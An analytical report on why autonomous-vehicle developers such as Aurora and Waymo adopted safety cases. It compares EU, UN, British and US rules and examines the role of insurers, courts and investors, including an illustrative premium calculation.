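Aurora published its Safety Case Framework on 17 August 2021, almost four years before its commercial driverless launch. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the first version showed the top four levels of claims. The top claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora supports it with claims under five headings: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

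Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that the company tailors this framework to each use. Trucks with operators on board had their own safety cases, which included claims about how Aurora hired and trained those operators. California still doesn't require a safety case for testing with an operator on board.

In Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, the company made a public commitment: "We will not launch driverless operations until our safety case is closed." It also described how it closes a claim. Suppose the claim is that a truck will detect a person lying in its lane. Aurora's trucks rarely meet pedestrians on the highway, so its engineers collect data on people lying in the road at test tracks. For this claim, the steps would run as follows:

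1. The team writes down what would satisfy the claim, for instance detection from a set distance whichever way the person is lying.
2. Engineers gather the evidence from track tests, simulation and road driving.
3. A safety case lead, an employee who assesses evidence, accepts it or asks for more.
4. Once the evidence meets the standard set at the start, the claim closes.

Setting the standard first makes it harder to lower it when a launch date is near.

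Aurora's measure of progress toward closing its safety case stood at 97 percent at the end of October 2024, about six months before its driverless launch. The timing is consistent with Aurora waiting for the safety case before launching, but other work could have taken just as long, and the figure doesn't show what the remaining 3 percent contained. It also doesn't measure risk, because one open claim about people lying in the road could matter more than a dozen about record-keeping.

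Aurora's own leaders made the final decision. A Safety Review Board of senior managers from areas such as software, hardware and operations signs off on the release, and chief executive Chris Urmson is the accountable executive. If a truck fails a requirement, the board can have the problem fixed, have the risk reduced or accept the risk, so a closed safety case doesn't mean that the truck met every requirement. The release process also includes business and legal considerations. An outside advisory board meets the company every month but has no vote in the decision as Aurora describes it.

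Aurora said in its launch statement that it had closed its safety case before it began regular driverless deliveries in April 2025. Its trucks had by then covered 1,200 miles without a driver.

Edge Case, formerly Edge Case Research, spent three months on its 2026 audit of Aurora's safety case, examining the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. Its announcement lists UL 4600 among the documents it used. Aurora's reference to "leading industry standards" had left that unclear. The audit went further than a check of company procedures, but Aurora had hired Edge Case, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he doesn't help choose projects or influence reports.

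### Waymo published its method and kept the case private

Waymo released a safety framework in 2020, ahead of its fully driverless service in the Phoenix area. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains how the company decides that a vehicle is ready. The paper links its basic principle, avoiding unreasonable risk, to ISO 26262 and SOTIF. Waymo was citing SOTIF less than two years after ISO published the first edition, even though that edition relied heavily on an attentive driver.

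Waymo's 2023 paper on building a case for safety explains the argument in more detail. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the approach as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo defines hazards and the criteria for accepting them at several layers. It then uses what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment to judge whether the claims, argument and evidence deserve trust.

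The dynamic part concerns how a safety case changes over time. Before a launch, it can only contain predictions of how the cars will behave. Suppose Waymo predicts that its taxis will brake hard without cause no more than once in 100,000 miles in a new city. If they do so twice as often in the first month, the prediction was wrong, and the engineers have to find out why. If the rate stays below the prediction, confidence grows with each month of driving. The *Journal of Safety Research* has since published the paper, according to the references in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025).

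In June 2025 Waymo published the twelve criteria it uses before a deployment. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says they apply to new areas, new vehicle platforms and safety-relevant software updates. California's permit rules don't clearly cover such updates. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the deployment decision. The criteria guide approval and inform the safety case, but Waymo doesn't explicitly promise, as Aurora does, to hold a launch if the case is unfinished.

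TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme in 2025. Its auditors read the policies for writing claims and choosing evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. Waymo reports that the programme met the AVSC's best practice for assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases. Edge Case's review of Aurora went deeper because it sampled the claims themselves, whereas TÜV SÜD's audit covered Waymo's processes.

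Waymo does not publish its safety case. In a March 2023 Verge article, company spokesperson Julia Ilina said developers typically share actual safety cases with regulators rather than the public because they contain sensitive business information. Under the 2017 law, no Texas agency had a procedure for receiving one.

### Placing the three companies

It is unclear how far Tesla has adopted safety cases. Texas did not require it to file one before the 2026 rules, so the lack of a filing there would prove nothing. The lack of a published case would prove little more, since Waymo keeps its own private. Crash rates or mileage totals would not settle the question either, because a safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. A public framework, a rule that ties launches to a finished case, or a named outside assessor would each be enough to show Tesla's degree of adoption.

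| Developer | Degree of adoption by mid-2026 | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Outside assessment; it had already made its launch depend on the case | Public framework, promise before launch, Edge Case review | Which risks its leaders accepted |
| Waymo | Outside assessment, of the programme rather than the claims | Published method and criteria, TÜV SÜD audit | The contents of the case |
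| Tesla | Not established | The evidence for the other two has no bearing on Tesla | Whether it has a safety case, and how far its launches depend on one |

Texas had the same rules for Aurora, Waymo and Tesla, so those rules cannot explain why Aurora publicly tied its launch to closing its safety case while Waymo published readiness criteria. Neither Aurora nor Waymo needed a Texas requirement to write a safety case. Both conclusions would hold even if Tesla turned out to have the most thorough safety case of the three.

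### Stricter states and expected rules

Aurora and Waymo also drove in states with stricter rules than Texas, and those rules might explain their safety cases. When Aurora published its framework in 2021, it was testing in the San Francisco Bay Area, Pittsburgh and Dallas, according to its announcement. Waymo had long operated in California.

But neither Pennsylvania nor California required a safety case then. California proposed its requirement in April 2025, when Aurora's framework was more than three years old and Waymo's paper was about two years old.

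The companies may still have been preparing for rules they expected, or trying to shape them. Waymo calls itself a long-time proponent of safety cases as the basis for regulation. When it published its 2023 paper, it also urged NHTSA not to adopt a "prescriptive" approach, according to a copy of a Verge article. A developer that wants regulators to set goals rather than detailed rules has good reason to show that it can make its own safety case. This is the best-supported explanation of how regulators could have influenced Waymo without requiring anything.

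Aurora also had reason to care what officials thought, because the Texas legislature could replace the light rules quickly, as it showed in 2025. Aurora briefed NHTSA, the NTSB, three Texas departments and local police before its launch, but no document shows that any of these agencies asked it for a safety case.

### Truck makers and freight customers

Truck makers had more influence over Aurora's driverless service than the Texas permit regime did. Aurora needs them to supply trucks with suitable steering and brakes, and works with them to connect its own system to the truck. Soon after the launch, PACCAR, which makes Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts.

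An important partner asked Aurora to put a person in the front seat of its driverless trucks, even though Aurora had closed its safety case. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, answered that the safety case showed this was unnecessary. The case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, and the trucks had driven more than 6,000 miles without a driver. Aurora agreed to the request anyway. An observer who had ridden in the back on some trips moved to the front seat, with no role in the driving.

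In July 2026, Aurora introduced a second generation of trucks with no observer in the front seat. The engineering company Roush had fitted these International trucks with Aurora's hardware and backup systems. Aurora closed its safety case for the new truck and hardware before launching them. PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved driving without an observer, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited in FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

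The dispute proves that a truck maker could change how Aurora operated, but PACCAR had asked for a person in the seat, not a better safety argument. There is less evidence that partners wanted a safety case. In 2021, when PACCAR, Volvo and Toyota were already partners, Aurora listed partners, customers, regulators and the public as outside audiences for its framework. The chief executive of Hirschbach Motor Lines, a launch customer, praised Aurora's "transparent, safety-focused approach" in the launch announcement. Such praise is common in press releases, and he didn't claim that Hirschbach had required a safety case.

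### People who carried the method

Nat Beuse worked at NHTSA before he led safety at Uber's self-driving division and then at Aurora. Aurora published its framework eight months after it agreed to buy Uber's division, so he and his colleagues may have brought the method with them.

Aurora's advisory board also connected it with the same circle. An early list of members on Aurora's website includes Victoria Nneji of Edge Case Research, who had presented UL 4600 with a colleague in 2020, and Jeff Runge, a former head of NHTSA. But Aurora had a seat on the UL 4600 panel before it agreed to buy Uber's division, so it could have learned about safety cases without hiring anyone from Uber.

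Staff movement therefore explains Aurora's expertise well, but it explains less well why the company adopted the method. Hiring a safety chief didn't force Aurora to delay revenue until he was satisfied; Urmson and the other leaders had to agree to that. Staff movement also doesn't explain Waymo's approach, which the company developed without taking over Uber's team.

The AVSC's guidance on assessing safety cases came too late to have started the practice at either company. Aurora's *Guiding the Industry*, published after the April 2025 launch, describes the consortium's new best practice for substantiating safety cases and Aurora's part in it. Waymo's auditors used AVSC guidance later that year. The consortium seems to have written down what leading members already did, as it may have done earlier with its rules for test drivers.

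### How far three companies can take the argument

Only Aurora and Waymo provide enough evidence for a comparison, and they aren't independent of each other. Waymo began as Google's self-driving project, and former Google staff helped found Aurora. Both belong to the AVSC and have hired TÜV SÜD. They may have adopted safety cases because of people and habits they shared before either drove in Texas.

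Their businesses also differ. Aurora launched with heavy trucks on one highway route and depended on outside truck makers, while Waymo runs taxis through cities. Either difference could explain why Aurora made a public promise about its launch and Waymo didn't.

Torc, another truck developer, is also building a driverless safety case and makes its chief safety officer accountable for all of it. But most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and careful companies may be more willing to publish than those that wrote a poor safety case or decided against having one.

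Texas is also an imperfect example of a place without regulation, because federal vehicle standards still applied there and NHTSA could act against an unsafe vehicle in any state. The comparison rules out a Texas permit as the cause of these two safety cases, but it cannot show what Aurora and Waymo would have done if no regulator anywhere could have stopped them.

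## Approval rules in Europe and Britain, and self-certification in the United States

Aurora and Waymo did not need a federal official's approval to launch in Texas. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards and NHTSA acts afterwards if something is wrong. The European Union uses type approval, which, unlike self-certification, requires the maker to persuade an outside authority to approve a vehicle before selling it. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares the two systems.

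### Why an approval needs an argument

For a headlamp or a tyre, an approval authority can run a fixed test and sign if the part passes. The hypothetical shuttle between the railway station and the campus is harder to approve. An official can put a dummy on the crossing, wait for the low sun and watch the shuttle stop, but she learns little from this about how it handles wet asphalt in December or a child stepping out from behind a parked van. She could go on adding tests for years, but at some point she has to sign or refuse. To sign, she needs reasons to believe that the shuttle copes with situations nobody tested, and the company that built it is in the best position to supply those reasons.

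The European Commission gave much the same reason for its rules on approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) explains that performance requirements and tests are not enough "given the complexity of automated driving systems". The manufacturer must also document that its system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Few decisions in this history have a motive so clearly recorded by the people who made them, at the time they made them.

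The demand for safety cases arose only when officials had to approve a system that tests could not cover. Type approval alone did not create it, since European authorities approved ordinary cars for decades largely on the basis of fixed tests.

Under self-certification, companies don't need NHTSA's approval before a launch, so they don't have to convince the agency beforehand that a vehicle is safe. US law also makes a safety case hard to require. Federal vehicle standards must "be stated in objective terms", as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out, and courts enforce this strictly. A braking distance is objective, but competent engineers can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing.

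### What the EU requires

As first adopted in August 2022, the EU regulation covered three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a predefined route, and automated valet parking. The campus shuttle would fall under the second. The shuttle's glare problem also appears in the regulation, where the Commission's definition of critical scenarios mentions "low sunlight glaring cameras".

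To get approval, the shuttle company would describe its sensors and operational design domain, state its acceptance criteria, and explain how it chose the normal, critical and failure scenarios it tested. It would have to declare that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, and explain how the design keeps it safe when a part fails or the sun blinds the camera. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, would assess this material, including any simulation results. The company would also need a safety management system (SMS) and would have to report data from the road once the shuttle is in use.

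The articles refer to documentation and a "safety concept" where an American developer would probably write "safety case". The content is similar, with one overall claim supported by an account of the hazards and test results.

The European Commission also sets a benchmark that UL 4600 leaves open. It treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The shuttle's company would therefore have to compare the shuttle with something like a human-driven minibus on the same kind of route, rather than with all traffic in the country, which includes motorways and drunk drivers.

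Some of the EU regulation's wording comes from standards. The regulation defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from, among other things, "functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality", which is the vocabulary of SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality). The British standards body BSI had suggested in 2022 that regulators might draw on SOTIF, and the EU's drafters evidently did.

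This regulation does not cover cars that hand the driving back to a person. For those cars, the Commission planned to make UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, compulsory in the EU.

### The UN's worldwide rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. It held two votes on identical texts because its members belong to two different treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. More than half of its 62 parties voted, all in favor. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted for the text under the 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

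The 1958 version is not yet law. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but that doesn't fit the treaty's timetable.

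The rules make the safety case central. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group presented the drafts in March 2026 and explained that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The performance requirements are broad. For example, Sidley quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Track tests alone cannot establish this, so the manufacturer has to argue for it using evidence from track tests, road driving and simulation. Authorities can then ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

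The manufacturer must also justify its choice of tests. Foretellix, which sells testing software and so has an interest in the subject, quotes the relevant paragraph in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The safety case has to explain how the manufacturer selected scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD [operational design domain] and its boundaries", and what measure and target it used to judge that coverage reasonable. For the shuttle, 300 successful runs in June would not meet this requirement if the service also runs in winter.

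Governments are still working out how to assess a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a paper dated 30 September 2026, British officials listed requirements in the new regulation that have no matching assessment provision, as well as assessment provisions that don't correspond to any requirement. An authority could therefore have to enforce a requirement without an agreed way to check it.

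Two days later, Japan raised a deeper difficulty about the single AI models that some developers now use for the whole driving task, from camera picture to steering. The shuttle's argument relied on one identifiable function, which detects when the picture has washed out and slows the vehicle. A single model may have no such part, and engineers may struggle to explain afterwards why the vehicle acted as it did. Japan proposed working out which requirements these systems need before amending the text.

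### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, adds an authorisation stage to ordinary type approval, followed by monitoring once vehicles are in use, according to Mondaq. To be authorised, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test, which requires that it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling or monitoring it. Each vehicle also needs an authorised entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for ensuring it continues to pass.

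The government has not yet settled what "safely" means. It published ten draft safety principles on 17 June 2026, and the consultation on them closed on 9 September, according to the National Law Review (2026). For example, under the draft, vehicles should respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and stay within their designed limits. Under the Act, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

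The ten principles describe how a vehicle should drive. None mentions a safety case or sets out how a company should show that its vehicle drives that way. An applicant will still have to persuade the Secretary of State that it does, and "behave in a predictable manner" is no easier to test exhaustively than the UN's ban on causing collisions.

The tenth principle would restrict the evidence a company could use. Comparisons with human drivers should represent comparable places, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A developer with good crash figures from Phoenix would have to show that they hold for London. It would also have to exclude drunk and distracted drivers from the human figures, which would lower the human crash rate and make it harder to beat.

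According to Mondaq, British law will also make it an offence to give false or misleading safety information about automated vehicles, and the individual whom the company nominates as responsible can be liable too. California can take away a permit for the same conduct, as it did with Cruise. But many provisions of the British Act are not yet in force. The Department for Transport offers a code of practice as guidance for trials, such as those Waymo, Wayve and Baidu planned for London in 2026.

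### A decade of voluntary disclosure in the United States

Between 2016 and 2025 NHTSA took several steps on automated driving safety, none of which required developers to write a safety case. In September 2016 it asked developers to send it letters assessing the safety of their vehicles, and in September 2017 it invited them to publish self-assessments. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended making the self-assessments compulsory, but NHTSA declined. Late in 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a possible framework for automated driving safety. Around the start of 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating companies' vehicles.

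NHTSA is now revising its voluntary guidance. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026, and the possible chapters include one on safety cases and one on SMS, according to NHTSA's summary for the UN working group, listed on GlobalAutoRegs. Comments stay open until July 2027, so new guidance is unlikely to appear soon.

In January 2026, Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released a discussion draft of a bill that would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system without having developed a safety case for it. The safety case would have to include, among other things, a full description of the operational design domain, the hazard analyses and the manufacturer's acceptance criteria. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the requirement into a federal safety standard.

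A description of the manufacturer's safety management system would be optional. That is a strange choice, given that investigators of Tempe and Cruise attributed much of the trouble to how the companies were run. The EU and the UN both require such a system.

### Submitted or only kept

People who followed the bill disagreed about whether manufacturers would have to submit the safety case to anyone. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that companies would submit it to NHTSA. The Center for Auto Safety's director told a House hearing that they would not have to, and compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in" (Brooks, 2026, *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*).

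Brooks was more accurate. The January draft requires the manufacturer to complete a safety case for each version of its system and provide it to the Secretary of Transportation "upon request", but it does not require routine filing or approval. "Never" is too strong, though, as Brooks acknowledged when he told the committee that NHTSA could demand the document in a crash investigation.

A clause quoted by Sidley would stop states from prohibiting the sale of an automated vehicle "if the manufacturer develops a safety case". A company could therefore gain protection from state bans by writing a safety case that no official had read. California's own safety case requirement might be at risk, but Sidley expects disputes over individual state rules. It also thinks states could keep some powers over vehicles already in use, such as revoking a licence.

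Even if NHTSA asked for a safety case and disliked it, the agency might find it hard to act. Under the draft, a system must be able to "respond appropriately" to pedestrians likely to be nearby. The shuttle company might argue in its safety case that slowing to walking pace in glare is appropriate, while NHTSA thinks the shuttle should stop. Both positions are reasonable, and the company could argue in court that a standard containing the word "appropriately" isn't objective. The draft lets NHTSA set objective requirements for what a safety case contains. NHTSA could use these to check whether the company had covered glare, but not whether it had dealt with glare well enough.

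In February a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance the bill. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Other opponents objected to the bill's limits on state power and its weak data reporting.

Truck legislation has advanced more easily. On 22 May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for automated trucks (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. The draft SELF DRIVE Act would not require that comparison, only that manufacturers support their own conclusion that their vehicle is safe.

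### NHTSA's plan for measurable tests

In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a different approach. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and write tests to measure them. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, and he hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends.

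Only weeks earlier, the United States had voted for a UN text that plays down pass/fail criteria. The two positions are legally compatible. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that votes for a global regulation is expected to start the process of adopting it, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt this one.

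Recent events lend some support to the argument for tests. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. These failures happened on the road even though Waymo had an audited safety case programme. An official can set up an encounter with a school bus and its flashing lights on a track, and every company would face the same test.

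The Tempe crash shows the limits of that approach. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It might still have passed a test with a dummy on a marked crossing, and the company would then have been certain that it complied. Engineers can also tune a system to a test they know in advance. A good safety case has to cover situations the tests leave out, which is why the EU requires both and presents the documentation as a supplement to its tests. The draft SELF DRIVE Act also partly combines the two, since its safety case must explain how the vehicle achieves a list of competencies.

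### Which came first

| Place | Early company practice | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | French carmakers' paper on safety argumentation, 2019 | Regulation of August 2022 |
| Britain | Developers such as Waymo arrive with methods they already use | Act of 2024, much of it not in force |
| United States, federal | Uber's framework in 2019, Aurora's in 2021 | None yet |

Companies were ahead of the law everywhere, but in Europe the timing is weaker evidence that they acted independently of regulators. French carmakers knew in 2019 that an authority would have to approve their cars, and ISO had already shown its SOTIF work to UN regulators. Industry associations also helped draft the UN rules. The companies were probably preparing for a duty they expected and were helping to shape.

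The UN's regulators wanted to settle the rules before automated vehicles arrived. According to The Star's *UN* (2024), François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, defended this approach and compared it with what regulators had done for electric cars. By 2024, Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in American cities.

The US federal government never required a safety case, so federal regulation can't explain why US developers wrote their first ones. A wish to sell in Europe is also a weak explanation, because Uber and Aurora published their frameworks before the EU regulation existed. Waymo's 2023 paper came after the regulation, but the company had already published its approach to readiness in 2020. Any of the three could have followed the European drafts, so the dates don't rule out some influence on what they wrote.

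Europe could have more influence from 2027. A US company that wants to sell in countries that apply the 1958 version will need a safety case that satisfies a foreign authority, and it could then use the same document at home with little extra work. Manufacturers had worried that vehicles they developed for one market would be shut out of others, so they have a reason to follow the strictest text. China's delegate told the working party in January 2026 that China was already writing national rules based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions of its own.

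## Insurers, courts and investors: whether money at risk drove adoption

No US law required Uber, Aurora or Waymo to write their first safety cases, but a serious crash could still cost any of them a great deal of money. An insurer, a court or an investor could have demanded a safety case, but there is little evidence that any did. No public document shows a developer losing insurance cover, or paying more for it, because it lacked a safety case or ignored SOTIF or UL 4600.

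### What insurers asked to see

Insurers came closest to demanding a safety case in British road trials. In 2021 the transport research company TRL published *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials*, which advises insurers to request the safety case before deciding whether to cover a trial, at what premium and on what terms. Motor insurers normally set premiums using the car's model and the driver's age and address. They have no such information for a prototype that drives itself, so they use the safety case instead.

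In a trial called StreetWise, TRL assessed safety and Direct Line, the trial's insurer, assessed insurance and liability whenever the developer, Five, changed its driving system or wanted to use it on new kinds of road. TRL doesn't report that Direct Line ever refused a change or adjusted the premium. TRL had written the safety case for which it acted as independent assessor, and it sells such reviews to insurers.

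TRL co-wrote PAS 1881, the British specification for trial safety cases on which the guidance is based. It requires the safety case to contain the insurance certificate, but an insurer that follows the guidance wants to see the safety case before it issues the certificate. The insurer and the trial team therefore have to finish their documents together.

British insurers have asked for less as trials give way to approved vehicles. Thatcham Research and ABI's *Insurer Requirements for Automated Vehicles* (2024) called for a transparent authorisation process. By September 2026, insurers' main concerns were access to vehicle data, shifting liability and cyber risk, according to Mondaq's *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is moving into its next phase* (2026). The manufacturer will present its safety case to the approval authority.

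American insurers seem to have asked only whether a developer followed the standards. Ben Lewis worked at a large US insurer before he joined Edge Case Research, the company that led the drafting of UL 4600. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast episode *Edge Case Research*, he recalled that underwriters would ask whether a developer followed ISO 26262, tick a box if it said yes, and do little to verify the answer. Lewis was by then promoting a rival method, but his account is the most direct description of what insurers did before UL 4600 appeared.

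Edge Case planned to go much further by assessing each developer's safety case against UL 4600, monitoring its safety performance indicators and rewarding improvement. It proposed this after Liberty Mutual, which joined the UL 4600 panel, invested in the company in 2019 to learn how to select and price the risks of automated driving. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, and the software company Ansys led the same funding round. A notice in Insurtech Magazine (2023) announced the launch of Edge Case Insurance and a possible partnership with Apollo ibott, a specialist insurer at Lloyd's of London. No public record shows that anyone bought a policy tied to safety cases in this way.

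Apollo has insured automated vehicles since 2015. Its president, Chris Moore, said in a 2026 interview, William Blair's *Autonomous Vehicles and the Evolving Auto Insurance Market*, that Apollo assesses the risk of every applicant and then charges by the mile, using its own loss data blended with figures for human drivers. A safety case could inform that assessment, but Moore focuses on miles and collisions.

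Other policies provide similar evidence. The broker Marsh (2026) announced that Apollo underwrites a programme for Uber's automated-vehicle partners at "preferred rates, reflecting their unique safety performance", but didn't mention a safety case or a standard. Marsh also arranged cover for the truck developer Bot Auto. According to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto partners with Marsh for custom autonomous truck fleet insurance*, a Marsh director said that qualifying required risk mitigation "beyond standard industry practices", but he didn't say what that involved.

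The insurance policy for Oxbotica's first British road trip with nobody on board, in 2022, used one part of a safety case, the operational design domain. The insurer set a separate rate for each domain, according to *Oxbotica explains why insurance is inseparable from autonomy* (James, 2023).

Uber gives its partners a clearer reason to write a safety case than their insurers do. Developers have to submit a safety plan before their vehicles can join the Uber platform. Uber (2025) encourages them to adopt a safety case framework but doesn't require one, though a complete safety case would typically satisfy the safety part of the plan. Uber judges whether the submission is credible without verifying the evidence behind it.

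### What a discount would be worth

An insurer could require a safety case for cover or offer a discount for one. The illustrative calculation below uses invented figures, though its claim rates are close to those of human drivers. A fleet of 100 robotaxis drives 5 million miles a year. It averages three property claims and one injury claim per million miles, and each year it has a 2 percent chance of a disaster that costs $20 million. The policy pays at most $5 million per crash. The insurer believes that a developer with an independently reviewed safety case is a fifth less likely to have each kind of claim.

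| Yearly cost | No reviewed safety case | Reviewed safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Property claims, $10,000 each | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| Injury claims, $70,000 each | $350,000 | $280,000 |
| Disaster, up to the policy limit | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected loss | $600,000 | $480,000 |
| Premium, with a quarter for expenses and profit | $800,000 | $640,000 |

The discount is $160,000 a year, or 3.2 cents a mile. If ten engineers maintain the safety case at a total cost of $2 million a year, the discount pays for 8 percent of their work. The fleet would have to be more than twelve times as large for the discount to cover the full cost. Each month of delay loses a fleet that earns $2 a mile about $830,000 in revenue, more than five years of discounts.

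A refusal to insure would put much more pressure on a developer, which may not be allowed to drive at all without cover. This would work only if insurers agreed on the condition or the developer had no other insurer to turn to. In 2022 insurers had no consistent approach to these vehicles, and very few had a team for them, according to the slides in Apollo ibott's *Driving the NEXT in motor risk* (2022).

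### Pricing from claims per mile

Once a fleet has driven far enough, insurers have a claims record, which is a more familiar kind of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies that compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers in the same areas. The first covered 3.8 million miles without a human behind the wheel, in which Waymo had no injury claims, according to Waymo (2023). Insurance Journal (2023) reports that property claims were 76 percent less frequent than in Swiss Re's baseline for human drivers, which was built from more than 600,000 claims.

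The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 88 percent in property claims and 92 percent in injury claims. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26, according to a Waymo passage quoted by Human Progress. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 72 and 99 percent, allowing for chance alone, which is still a large improvement. Both injury claims were still open, and Waymo had an interest in the study's outcome.

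Waymo published its approach to safety cases in the year of the first study, but the claims figures don't depend on whether it wrote one. They measure how its cars performed on the roads they used, with the software they ran at the time. A new developer has no such record, and Waymo has none for cities it hasn't entered.

When actuaries have little data on a group, their standard method is to give the group's own record a weight between zero and one and take the rest of the estimate from a larger pool. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. The four cities' own records get weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each city's estimate still comes from elsewhere. To price coverage in a new city, Jang measures how closely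 its roads, traffic and pedestrians resemble those of cities where Waymo already drives. The model also treats each software release as a possible change in the risk.

The model has terms for cities, road conditions and software versions, but not for the quality of a developer's safety argument. Yet a safety case would be most useful to an insurer in the situation Jang describes, before a launch in a new place. Suppose a fleet from Phoenix is about to start in Boston. The pooled figures include no driving in snow, but the safety case should explain how the cars detect lane markings under slush and what they do if they can't. The insurer needs that explanation less as claims accumulate in Boston. A discount for a good safety case would therefore be easiest to justify while the fleet is small, when the discount is worth least to the developer.

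In January 2026 the digital insurer Lemonade cut its per-mile rate by roughly half, based on driving data, for Teslas using Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise, according to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026). Lemonade uses data from the cars to tell automated miles from human ones, and expects to cut the rate further as Tesla improves the software.

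### Low limits and self-insurance

The illustrative premium excludes most of the loss from a severe crash. If a crash costs $20 million and the policy limit is $5 million, the developer owes the other $15 million. At a 2 percent chance of such a crash each year, the developer's expected annual cost is $300,000, three times the insurer's. An insurer has no reason to charge for losses above its limit or to demand evidence about them.

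Five million dollars is nevertheless a high requirement for American motor insurance. Apollo ibott compares it with $35,000 for a private car in California and typically $1 million for ride-hailing companies, and attributes the difference to a lack of trust and to developers' wealth. Until its recent reforms, Texas required no more cover for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars. Claims can exceed $5 million, however. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its robotaxi dragged in San Francisco.

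Large developers may also prefer to carry part of the risk themselves. Apollo ibott expected most companies that could afford it to do so, because whoever handles the claims can influence the resulting case law. A self-insured developer has a strong reason to avoid crashes because it pays for them directly. But no underwriter asks to see its safety case, so it could make its vehicles safer through better brakes or more testing without writing one.

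### Who paid after Tempe

Uber settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the Tempe crash, on undisclosed terms, so no jury in their case decided whether a reasonable company would have tested as Uber did. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney in Arizona found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator was instead charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

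The threat of prosecution could have influenced the changes Uber made to its cars and crews in 2018, when nobody yet knew whether the company would be charged. It explains the Safety Case Framework less well, because Uber published that four months after the threat had passed. Other developers would have learned that a company could settle quickly and avoid prosecution while its test operator faced criminal charges. That outcome gave them little reason to write safety cases, though Uber also lost months of testing and its Arizona operation because of the crash.

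Tesla lost a much more expensive case. In April 2019 a Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her companion. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible. Its share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

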